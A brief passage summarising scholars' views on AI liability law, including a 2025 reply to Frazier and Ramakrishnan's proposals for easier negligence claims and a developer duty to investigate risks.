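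He still puts liability first, and his 2025 reply to Frazier added the argument that rules need more prior agreement. Ramakrishnan now wants courts to make negligence claims easier to win, but he also wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate their risks.
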